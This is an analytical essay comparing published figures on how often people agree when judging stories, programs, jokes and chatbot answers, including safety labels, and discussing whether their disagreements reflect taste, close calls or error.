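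*BigCodeArena* (2025) measures agreement on coding comparisons. Visitors to a public website ran programs written by two AI models and voted for the one they preferred. Two programmers, each with more than five years' experience, rejudged 470 of these conversations, also by running the code, with up to ten minutes for each. They agreed with each other 83.2% of the time (κ = 0.67). One agreed with the original voters 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%.

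All three of the study's κ values match the forced-choice formula, so its percentages can be compared with those for stories. Motwani and colleagues' three writing professionals agreed on 80.5% of story pairs. The programmers' figure of 83.2% is 2.7 points higher, a difference smaller than that figure's own margin of error of about three points.

It is easy to agree that a program that crashes is worse than one that works, so agreement is probably lower than 83.2% when both programs work. The researchers attribute most of the remaining disagreement to differences in how the programs handled inputs, error messages and interaction with the user, often when both programs ran successfully.

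Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, removed correctness from the comparison by collecting 2,944 pairs of working Python programs that differed in one respect, such as the number of explanatory comments. Three experts from a pool of 73 rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). For one pair of programs that generated Fibonacci numbers, two experts gave a 1, favouring the version with few comments, and the third gave a 5.

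Mokhova and colleagues chose not to calculate an agreement coefficient because they regard these preferences as subjective, with no correct answer. A coefficient doesn't require a correct answer, though, and the gaps they published between experts' ratings allow a rough estimate. Two people picking among the six answers at random would differ by 1.94 points on average. The last column below compares each gap with that figure, similar to the way Krippendorff's alpha is calculated.

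| How the two programs differ | Average gap between two experts | Approximate α |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of commenting | 1.93 | 0.01 |
| Division into separate parts | 1.81 | 0.07 |
| Computational complexity | 1.67 | 0.14 |
| Readability | 1.49 | 0.23 |
| All pairs | 1.74 | 0.10 |

These estimates assume that experts used all six answers equally often. If they chose answers near the middle more often when judging readability, the smaller gap could reflect weaker preferences instead of more agreement.

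To qualify, each expert had to identify correctly, in eight pairs, which program had more comments, more separate parts or greater complexity. They could all see the differences they disagreed about, so their low agreement is good evidence of different tastes or working habits. Even on complexity, where one program is more efficient by a standard measure, the experts did not all make the same assumptions about how people would use the program.

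Two studies of Java code found different levels of agreement among programmers about readability. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) reported an agreement (α) of 0.14 among developers of varied experience, and no higher than 0.16 within any level of expertise. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) reported agreement of 0.78 among developers with similar backgrounds.

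Similar training may explain part of this difference, as it may for graduates of writing programmes. The studies also use different statistics. The second study interprets its values using thresholds for intraclass correlation, which can describe one rater or the average of a group. If the 0.78 describes an average, a group of about 22 developers with a single-rater reliability of 0.14 would reach it too. In the first study, the majority also rated 93 of the 109 snippets easy to read, and such lopsided answers lower α.

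### Labelling harm and choosing the safer answer

Safety researchers ask two kinds of question: whether a single request or answer is harmful, and which of two answers is safer.

For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two professionals who knew mobile apps well followed a written safety protocol to label 198 actions by AI agents that operate phones as safe, unsafe or failed attempts. The 95% interval for κ was 0.69 to 0.85. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rated how harmful users' requests were, and κ was 0.55 after the researchers merged the four grades into two. The researchers had chosen requests that a strong automatic filter had misjudged, so people would probably agree more about ordinary ones.

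Choosing the safer of two answers appears to be harder. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed on 66.5% of safety comparisons and 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons. The answers came from early versions of a small model, Alpaca-7B, and about half of its answers to a set of test questions were harmful. Many pairs must have contained two harmful answers or two harmless ones. Workers would agree about 66.5% of the time if they were unanimous on a third of the pairs and chose at random on the rest.

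Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, give an example of two answers that both explain how to break into a government database. Both carry the label "severe harm", but annotators still had to compare them, and they picked one as more helpful and the other as less harmful. Two people could agree completely on the labels for such answers and still disagree about which is more harmful.

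Agreement among *Safe RLHF*'s workers fell to 61.7% when they gave one overall preference instead of judging helpfulness and safety separately. A detailed answer to a dangerous question can be more helpful but less safe, so an overall preference depends on how much weight a worker gives to each. The story panels showed no similar drop between single attributes and overall preference. HREF's leave-one-out figure for generation, the category that includes poems, implies a level of agreement of about 61.7%.

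Ji and colleagues report much higher agreement, from 83.8% to 88.2% between crowd workers, quality inspectors, managers and researchers. Three features of their procedure make these figures hard to compare with others:

- Annotators saw GPT-4's recommended labels and analysis before they decided, which would tend to draw their answers together.
- The guidelines settle many close cases. In one example, two answers explain how to steal corporate secrets, and annotators must prefer the shorter one because it contains the same information.
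- The guidelines class questions as "unmarkable" if the choice rests only on personal preference, and name creative writing as an example.

The third feature matters most because it removes the comparisons that would show whether people agree less about creative writing than about safety. It is also unclear whether the percentages refer to labels given to single answers or to choices between two answers.

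*SHARD* (2026) reports a smaller but simpler test of helpfulness. Three crowd workers compared each of 50 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, and their agreement was κ = 0.48. The researchers stress that all three workers disagreed with one another on only one pair. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because that can happen only when one worker prefers the first answer, another prefers the second and the third calls a tie.

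### A cross-check from eight fields

In an October 2026 compilation, Spangher, Ho and colleagues searched for published agreement figures on 1,270 criteria for judging texts in eight fields, including creative writing, humour, news and peer review. They called values of at least 0.80 high and those below 0.40 low.

The studies give the most detail on 65 criteria that AI models had trouble conveying to one another, and found human figures for 37 of them. Agreement was high for 6 of the 27 humour criteria, moderate for 15 and low for 6. It was high for 2 of the 10 criteria in news and peer review, moderate for 5 and low for 3. These proportions are similar, but both high values outside humour are correlations between averages for large groups. One compares lay people's trust in 60 news sources with that of fact-checkers, whose agreement with one another had a κ of 0.38.

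For the other criteria, agreement was low in 53% of the 679 cases with a figure. Leaving out one study of 48 stories, *Art or Artifice?*, would lower that share to about 45%. Many of the figures match their criteria only loosely. For instance, a figure for whether reviewers like a whole manuscript is often used in place of a figure for one of its qualities.

The compilation is more useful as a source of examples than as an average. Its examples show that experts in technical subjects can disagree as much as readers of fiction do. Across 48 studies of peer review, reviewers' mean κ was 0.17, slightly lower than that of Gurung and Lapata's fiction readers. In another study, 109 mathematicians were divided over whether a single proof was valid.

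### Which figures can stand side by side

The table groups the main figures by task. The percentages for stories, fiction excerpts, captions, single report subjects and tweets are estimates from earlier sections, not published values.

| Task | What people judged | Raters per item | Agreement | Selection and assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two | Stories, Motwani and colleagues | 3 writing professionals | 80.5%, κ = 0.55 | Trained model against untrained |
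| Choose one of two | Quality of fiction, Chakrabarty and colleagues | 3 trained writers | 77% and 84%, κ = 0.41 and 0.67 | Human excerpts against AI excerpts |
| Choose one of two | The same excerpts | 19 or 21 general readers | 55% and 63%, κ = 0.08 and 0.12 | Hasty readers removed |
| Choose one of two | Cartoon captions, Zhou and colleagues | 5 experts | 72% and 60%, κ = 0.36 and 0.23 | Pairs far apart and close in a public ranking |
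| Choose one of two | Programs, *BigCodeArena* | 2 programmers | 83%, κ = 0.67 | Random sample of public votes |
| Choose one of two | Research reports, Lv and colleagues | 3 experts | Law 75%, arts 67%, κ = 0.50 and 0.35 | Weak reports removed |
| Choose one of two | Chatbot answers, *Safe RLHF* | Crowd workers | Helpfulness 69%, safety 67%, overall 62% | Invalid pairs removed |
| Choose one of two | Following instructions, LLMBar | 2 researchers | 94% | Only pairs with an objectively better answer |
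| Choose, ties allowed | Chapters of novels, Gurung and Lapata | 3 people who work in creative writing | κ = 0.21 | Readers screened for care |
| Choose, ties allowed | Jokes, Ajayi and Mitra | 3 people | α = 0.42 | Only pairs of funny jokes |
| Choose, ties allowed | Helpfulness, *SHARD* | 3 crowd workers | κ = 0.48 | Random sample of prompts |
| Label or choose | Safety data, Ji and colleagues | Staff in four roles | 84% to 88% | GPT-4's advice shown, matters of taste excluded |
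| Classify one item | Whether a tweet is meant to be funny, Castro and colleagues | Volunteers | 81%, α = 0.57 | Careless volunteers removed |
| Classify one item | Whether a request is harmful, *Paved with True Intents* | 2 or more annotators | κ = 0.55 | Only requests that a filter misjudged |
| Classify one item | Whether a claim is true, *FEVER* | 5 annotators | κ = 0.68 | Random sample of claims |
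| Rate one item | How funny a tweet is, Castro and colleagues | Volunteers | α = 0.16 | Only tweets already judged humorous |
| Rate one item | How readable Java code is, *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* | Developers | α = 0.14 | Majority found most code readable |

Agreement figures can be compared only within the same kind of task, and even then only roughly. The figures for stories and programs are the most comparable, because in both cases experienced people made a simple choice and the researchers kept the disputed pairs. The trained writers' figures can also be compared with these, and so can the figures for legal reports and captions, though with less confidence.

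Among people without special training, agreement was somewhat lower for fiction (55% and 63%) than for the chatbot answers in *Safe RLHF* (62% to 69%). The subject could explain the gap, but the chatbot's answers may also have differed more in quality than the excerpts did. LLMBar's 94% and the safety data's 84% to 88% are not suitable benchmarks for stories or poems, because both sets leave out pairs without a clear winner.

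The same caution applies to the rows for single items. Volunteers agreed on whether a tweet was meant to be funny roughly as much as annotators agreed on whether a borderline request was harmful. Agreement was almost equally low on how funny a tweet was and how readable some Java code was, although lopsided answers lowered both values.

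## Whether the disagreement is taste, a close call or error

MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers, includes a request for a refried bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. One answer has a mumbling pot and the other has singing skillets. The people who compared the two answers disagreed about which was better.

They may have had different tastes, in which case each would probably make the same choice next month. The two recipes may have been so close in quality that each choice was little better than a coin toss. Or somebody may have made an error by skimming, clicking the wrong button or not knowing the poem. A low κ looks the same in all three cases, but each cause predicts something different if researchers change the study:

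| Cause | Asking the same person again | Using pairs further apart in quality | Better screening and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable difference in taste | Usually the same choice | Agreement rises if the better text suits both tastes | Little change |
| Close call | Frequent switching | Agreement rises | Little change |
| Careless or mistaken judgment | Frequent switching, unless the mistake is a lasting one | Agreement rises if the difference becomes hard to miss | Agreement rises |

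Screening out careless raters has made little difference to agreement on creative material where researchers have measured its effect. For the Spanish tweets, it raised α by only about 0.02. The quality gap between items matters more clearly: the caption experts agreed about ten percentage points more often when two captions were far apart in the public ranking. This is consistent with some disagreements being close calls, but captions can also rank equally when they divide the public into fans and critics. To tell indifference from opposed tastes, researchers need to know how strongly people prefer their choice, or whether they would choose the same way again.

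### Disputed chatbot answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined strength of preference in two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether one was significantly better, one was slightly better, or the two were tied. Their agreement, measured by weighted κ, was 0.268. About 39% of pairs were diverging, meaning that annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. In HelpSteer2, where the researchers inferred preferences from each annotator's separate scores for the two answers, the share was 24%.

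Close calls can't easily explain all of these disputes. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. These pairs make up more than a quarter of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and over 60% in HelpSteer2.

Three of the researchers read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories.

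| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
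| Claiming to be unable to answer | 4% | 4% |

Each column adds up to just over 160% because some disputed pairs have more than one cause; a typical pair has one or two. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers, and agreed only moderately about the full set of causes for each pair (κ = 0.59 and 0.58). If the percentages come from the 50 pairs, the true share for aesthetic taste in MultiPref, reported as 14%, could be anywhere from about 7% to 26%.

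Aesthetic taste looks like a minor cause of disagreement partly because the datasets contain requests of every kind. It could account for a much larger share of the disagreements about poems and stories. A lasting preference for short answers is also a matter of taste, though it is listed under verbosity in the table.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. They may well be right, but they can't test this with their categories. The "errors" in the table are faults in the chatbot's answers, which annotators may overlook or consider unimportant. No category covers annotators' own mistakes, such as a wrong click or a careless choice made when tired. If two people chose at random between a long answer and a short one and disagreed, a researcher could reasonably attribute the disagreement to verbosity.

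Lv and colleagues face a similar difficulty with research reports. Their best model matched the experts' labels 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time. The researchers attribute most of the model's remaining errors to ambiguous pairs, but two experts can also disagree about an unambiguous pair if one of them misses something.

### Asking the same person twice

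Asking people to judge the same work twice would help to separate stable taste from close calls and carelessness, but such repeat judgments are scarce. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people rarely rate the same output twice in the datasets companies use to train chatbots. Published figures are even harder to find for pairs of stories or poems, so the best available evidence comes from other material.

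In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A model wrote one answer with access to personal details about them and the other without. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. This difference would make sense if slight preferences are often close calls, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance.

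The 68% self-agreement would arise if each person had a favourite in every pair and picked it 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical tastes and the same inconsistency would also agree only 68% of the time. Inconsistency therefore lowers agreement between people, so a low agreement figure can exaggerate how much their tastes differ.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* shows how to separate disagreement between people from each person's own inconsistency. Participants rated the same faces twice. When they judged the gender of unfamiliar faces, each person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.87 on average, and different people's ratings correlated at 0.79. For how dominant a face looked, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. Much of the disagreement about dominance was therefore stable, with each person applying a standard that others didn't share.

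The same method works for liking. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, listeners' first and second ratings of the same voices correlated at 0.49 on average. Between 59% and 75% of the stable variation in their ratings was private taste, depending on the style of singing or speech. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, people also gave ratings in two sessions, this time of artworks and faces. If literature resembles voices, readers are fairly inconsistent, but much of the stable variation in their judgments is personal.

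Researchers have also retested people on written humour. *Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques* used a retest to estimate how accurately anyone could predict a person's ratings of ten jokes, half of them images. However, people rated each joke singly rather than choosing between two.

The same person sometimes scores the same text very differently at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who scored one exchange, in which a user says hello and a chatbot offers to help, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 the annotator had no real preference to report. In another 14, they thought the annotator had built a preference on the spot from whatever stood out at the time. One person scored a neutral answer about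 whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Because the researchers selected cases with large differences, these results don't show how common such changes are.

Two stories give readers more to respond to than a greeting does, but readers' preferences between them could be unstable in the same way. Someone who reads a quiet story after three noisy ones may prefer it because of the contrast. That preference is real at the time but may not last until the next session.

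People can be much more consistent when the question is easier. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again later, in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point.

### Consistent for the wrong reason

Making the same choice twice doesn't prove that a reader's taste differs from everyone else's. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could choose consistently, but they would be answering different questions. Similarly, a reader who takes "better" to mean more enjoyable may disagree with one who takes it to mean more original, even if they agree on how enjoyable and how original each piece is.

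Much of this kind of disagreement seems to remain even when people answer narrower questions, which should reduce it. In *COKE*, Joshi, Venkatapathy and colleagues calculated agreement in StoryER, a dataset in which people rated particular aspects of stories. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely their scores matched, was highest for how heartwarming a story was (0.37) and among the lowest for how funny it was (0.17). If these values describe single raters, two people would agree on which of two stories was more heartwarming about 62% of the time, and on which was funnier about 55% of the time.

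A consistent mistake can also look like taste. A reader who doesn't recognise irony will misread the same ironic story every time, and one who doesn't know "Jabberwocky" will keep marking down the bean recipe for its invented words.

Repeating some pairs is still a good way to catch careless annotators. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) finds mathematically that this works better than checking answers against an expert's under a wide range of conditions, especially when people are evenly divided. If half of all careful readers disagree with the expert, disagreement is weak evidence of carelessness. But the comparison assumes that committed annotators will usually repeat their choices, and on a close call a careful reader may change their mind as often as a careless one.

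Researchers can also check consistency without repeating any pair. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes looking for cycles, in which someone prefers the first text to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A person choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three. A thoughtful reader can also produce a cycle by judging by plot in one comparison and by prose in the next. Someone who always picks the longer text without reading it will never produce one.

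### Predicting one reader's choices

If readers have stable tastes, their past choices should help predict their future ones. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LiteraryTaste* with 60 readers, who each compared 100 pairs of literary texts. Three people judged each pair. The texts were 150-word extracts from old novels, modern fiction, amateur stories, workshop stories and poems, and some pairs included a text by an AI model.

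Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.14 across the 20 groups of three readers and ranged from −0.02 to 0.38. If the two answers were equally common, a kappa of 0.14 corresponds to about 57% raw agreement. Chance would produce some of the variation between groups but probably not all of it, so some groups seem to have had more similar tastes than others. Obvious carelessness is unlikely to explain the low average, because most participants had to pass attention checks and the researchers removed two earlier participants who had spent under ten seconds on each pair.

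Chung and colleagues then trained a small language model on 90 of one person's choices and tested it on the other ten, repeating this until they had tested every choice. It predicted individuals' choices with 75.8% accuracy. A similar model trained on the majority's choices was 67.7% accurate. If every pair split readers about 69:31, as a κ of 0.14 implies, always picking the public's favourite would predict an individual's choice 69% of the time. The 75.8% therefore looks like good evidence of personal taste.

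This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested each model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best score. With only ten test pairs, luck can raise that score a lot. A program that guessed at random in every round would score 74% on average in its best one. A real model's guesses change less from round to round, so luck would add less, but it could still add several percentage points. The majority's model was tested on about 200 pairs at a time, so it gained much less from the same procedure.

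Prompted chatbots showed the opposite pattern, predicting the majority's choices better than individual readers' choices. Given five of a reader's earlier choices, two commercial models predicted that reader's other choices only 55% to 56% of the time. Without any examples, one of them predicted the majority's choices about as well as the trained model did. Readers' answers to a survey about their habits and favourite genres didn't help much with prediction either.

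The model might also have learned preferences that most readers share, such as a dislike of a certain kind of AI prose. To isolate personal taste, researchers could test each reader's model on other readers' choices. If a model predicted its own reader's choices no better than other readers' choices, it would have learned nothing specific to that reader.

*PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025) used people's earlier choices and reviews to tailor new stories to them. The full method beat untailored stories in 98% of comparisons in one test, but an AI model judged the stories in place of the readers. This is good evidence that a model can write to a profile, but much weaker evidence that the person profiled would like the result. The researchers also recruited 14 graduate students to rate four sets of three stories written for them.

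### Two kinds of reader

Lasting differences in taste could also explain why some studies find that readers prefer AI stories and others find the opposite. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tested this idea on five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a program to predict which of two stories the reader had scored higher, and recorded which features it relied on most.

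A program then sorted the readers into two groups according to these features. One group was mainly general readers, whose scores depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The other was mainly critics and professional writers, whose scores depended more on themes, rhythm and emotional tone. Literature students fell into both groups. The program had no information about who was an expert, which makes the result more convincing.

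However, the experts and the general readers read different stories. Business students read short film synopses by ordinary people and by a small AI model, and preferred the AI versions 58% of the time. Critics compared stories from *The New Yorker* with AI imitations, and preferred the AI versions 2% of the time. The *New Yorker* stories were much stronger competition than the ordinary people's synopses, so we can't infer much about the readers' tastes from the gap between 58% and 2%. The features that predict a reader's scores also depend on how the stories differ. If every story in a set is equally easy to read, readability can't predict anyone's scores, however much readers care about it.

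Many of the individual profiles are also uncertain. The literature students scored about 13 stories each, which is very little evidence for estimating how much each of 17 features mattered to them. Marco and colleagues make a reasonable case that readers differ systematically, but the split into two groups could partly reflect differences among the five sets of stories. The experiment in which trained writers and general readers judged the same excerpts is better evidence that those two groups differ, although it can't show whether either group's preferences last.

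### From low agreement to "there is no single best story"

Low agreement can seem to prove that no story is the best, only the best for a particular reader. The argument needs four premises:

1. The disagreement is not mainly error.
2. Readers' preferences are stable.
3. Readers divide fairly evenly, with no clear majority.
4. Agreement among experts doesn't override the disagreement among everyone else.

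There is fairly good evidence that careless reading isn't the main cause of the disagreement. Gurung and Lapata's readers, for example, agreed little despite careful screening. A stronger reason to suspect error is that careful readers also miss things. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) suggests that experts and the crowd may have different preferences partly because the crowd doesn't notice expressions that make no sense in context. Attention checks would not catch this, because an attentive reader can still admire a meaningless metaphor.

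Stability has the least direct support. Listeners' ratings of voices suggest that aesthetic preferences can be personal and moderately stable, but choices between stories may be more or less stable than that. To see how much this matters, suppose that Chung and colleagues' readers were as inconsistent as the chatbot users, who agreed with themselves 68% of the time. This would happen if each reader picked their own favourite 80% of the time. Two readers with the same favourite would then agree 68% of the time, and two with opposite favourites 32%. To agree 57% of the time overall, they would need to have the same favourite in about 69% of pairs. Real differences in taste would then affect about 31% of pairs, not the 43% on which they disagreed. If readers agreed with themselves only 57% of the time, there might be no lasting difference in taste at all.

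Readers divide evenly on some pairs but not on many others. According to the forum post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, readers of the *New York Times* quiz split 50:50 between a passage from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian* and a version by Claude Opus 4.5. But a low κ doesn't show that readers are evenly split, since a 70:30 majority gives a κ of only 0.16. Small panels can't show it either. Even with the 25 votes per pair in *Artificial Hivemind*, an evenly divided public would produce a result of 16–9 or more lopsided about 23% of the time. Reliably distinguishing a 60:40 split from an even one takes around 200 votes.

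An old study of poetry illustrates how easy it is to overestimate disagreement. The critic I. A. Richards asked about 100 literature students to write their impressions of 13 poems, and concluded that he had received a hundred different verdicts. According to *On Elementary Affective Decisions*, a later statistical analysis found significant agreement on 37 of 40 scales, and very high agreement on liking. The poems were meant to differ in quality, which would have made agreement more likely. With 100 readers, agreement can be statistically significant even if any two of them often disagree.

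Readers may split evenly between two stories because each half loves one and dislikes the other, in which case the better story depends on the reader. An even split may also occur when nobody cares much either way, and then the stories may be equally good. We can't distinguish these cases in Jia and colleagues' LMArena sample, because its annotators judged only whether each answer was acceptable.

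Agreement on pairs is also an imperfect guide to whether one story stands out from all the others. Readers may be evenly divided over two mediocre stories while nearly all of them prefer a third. With three stories, it can also happen that every pair has a clear winner but no story beats both of the others. For example, a third of readers might rank a ghost story first, a love story second and a war story third, while another third rank them love, war, ghost, and the rest rank them war, ghost, love. Two thirds of readers then prefer the ghost story to the love story, two thirds prefer the love story to the war story, and two thirds prefer the war story to the ghost story.

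Trained writers agreed with one another far more than general readers did about the same excerpts, which could mean that there is a best text and untrained readers can't see it. Someone who thinks stories exist to please their readers can reply that expertise is irrelevant. That is true of enjoyment, just as a chef's opinion doesn't change whether a diner enjoys the soup, but it is less convincing for a question such as whether a metaphor makes sense, where an expert can point to the line and persuade the reader.

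The opposite argument is that experts' agreement shows literary quality is objective. This assumes that experts agree because they perceive quality, but they may agree because they learned the same rules. Kraus and Kroll describe a study in which researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers agreed closely because they all followed the same detailed definitions, but those definitions put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime. Few viewers would have recognised the result as a measure of violence.

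Writing programmes don't give definitions this strict, and their graduates can explain what they dislike about a sentence. But in the experiment with human and AI excerpts, two trained writers disagreed about quality in roughly a sixth to a quarter of comparisons. If their agreement shows that quality is objective, their disagreements still need explaining, and could again be due to taste, close calls or error.
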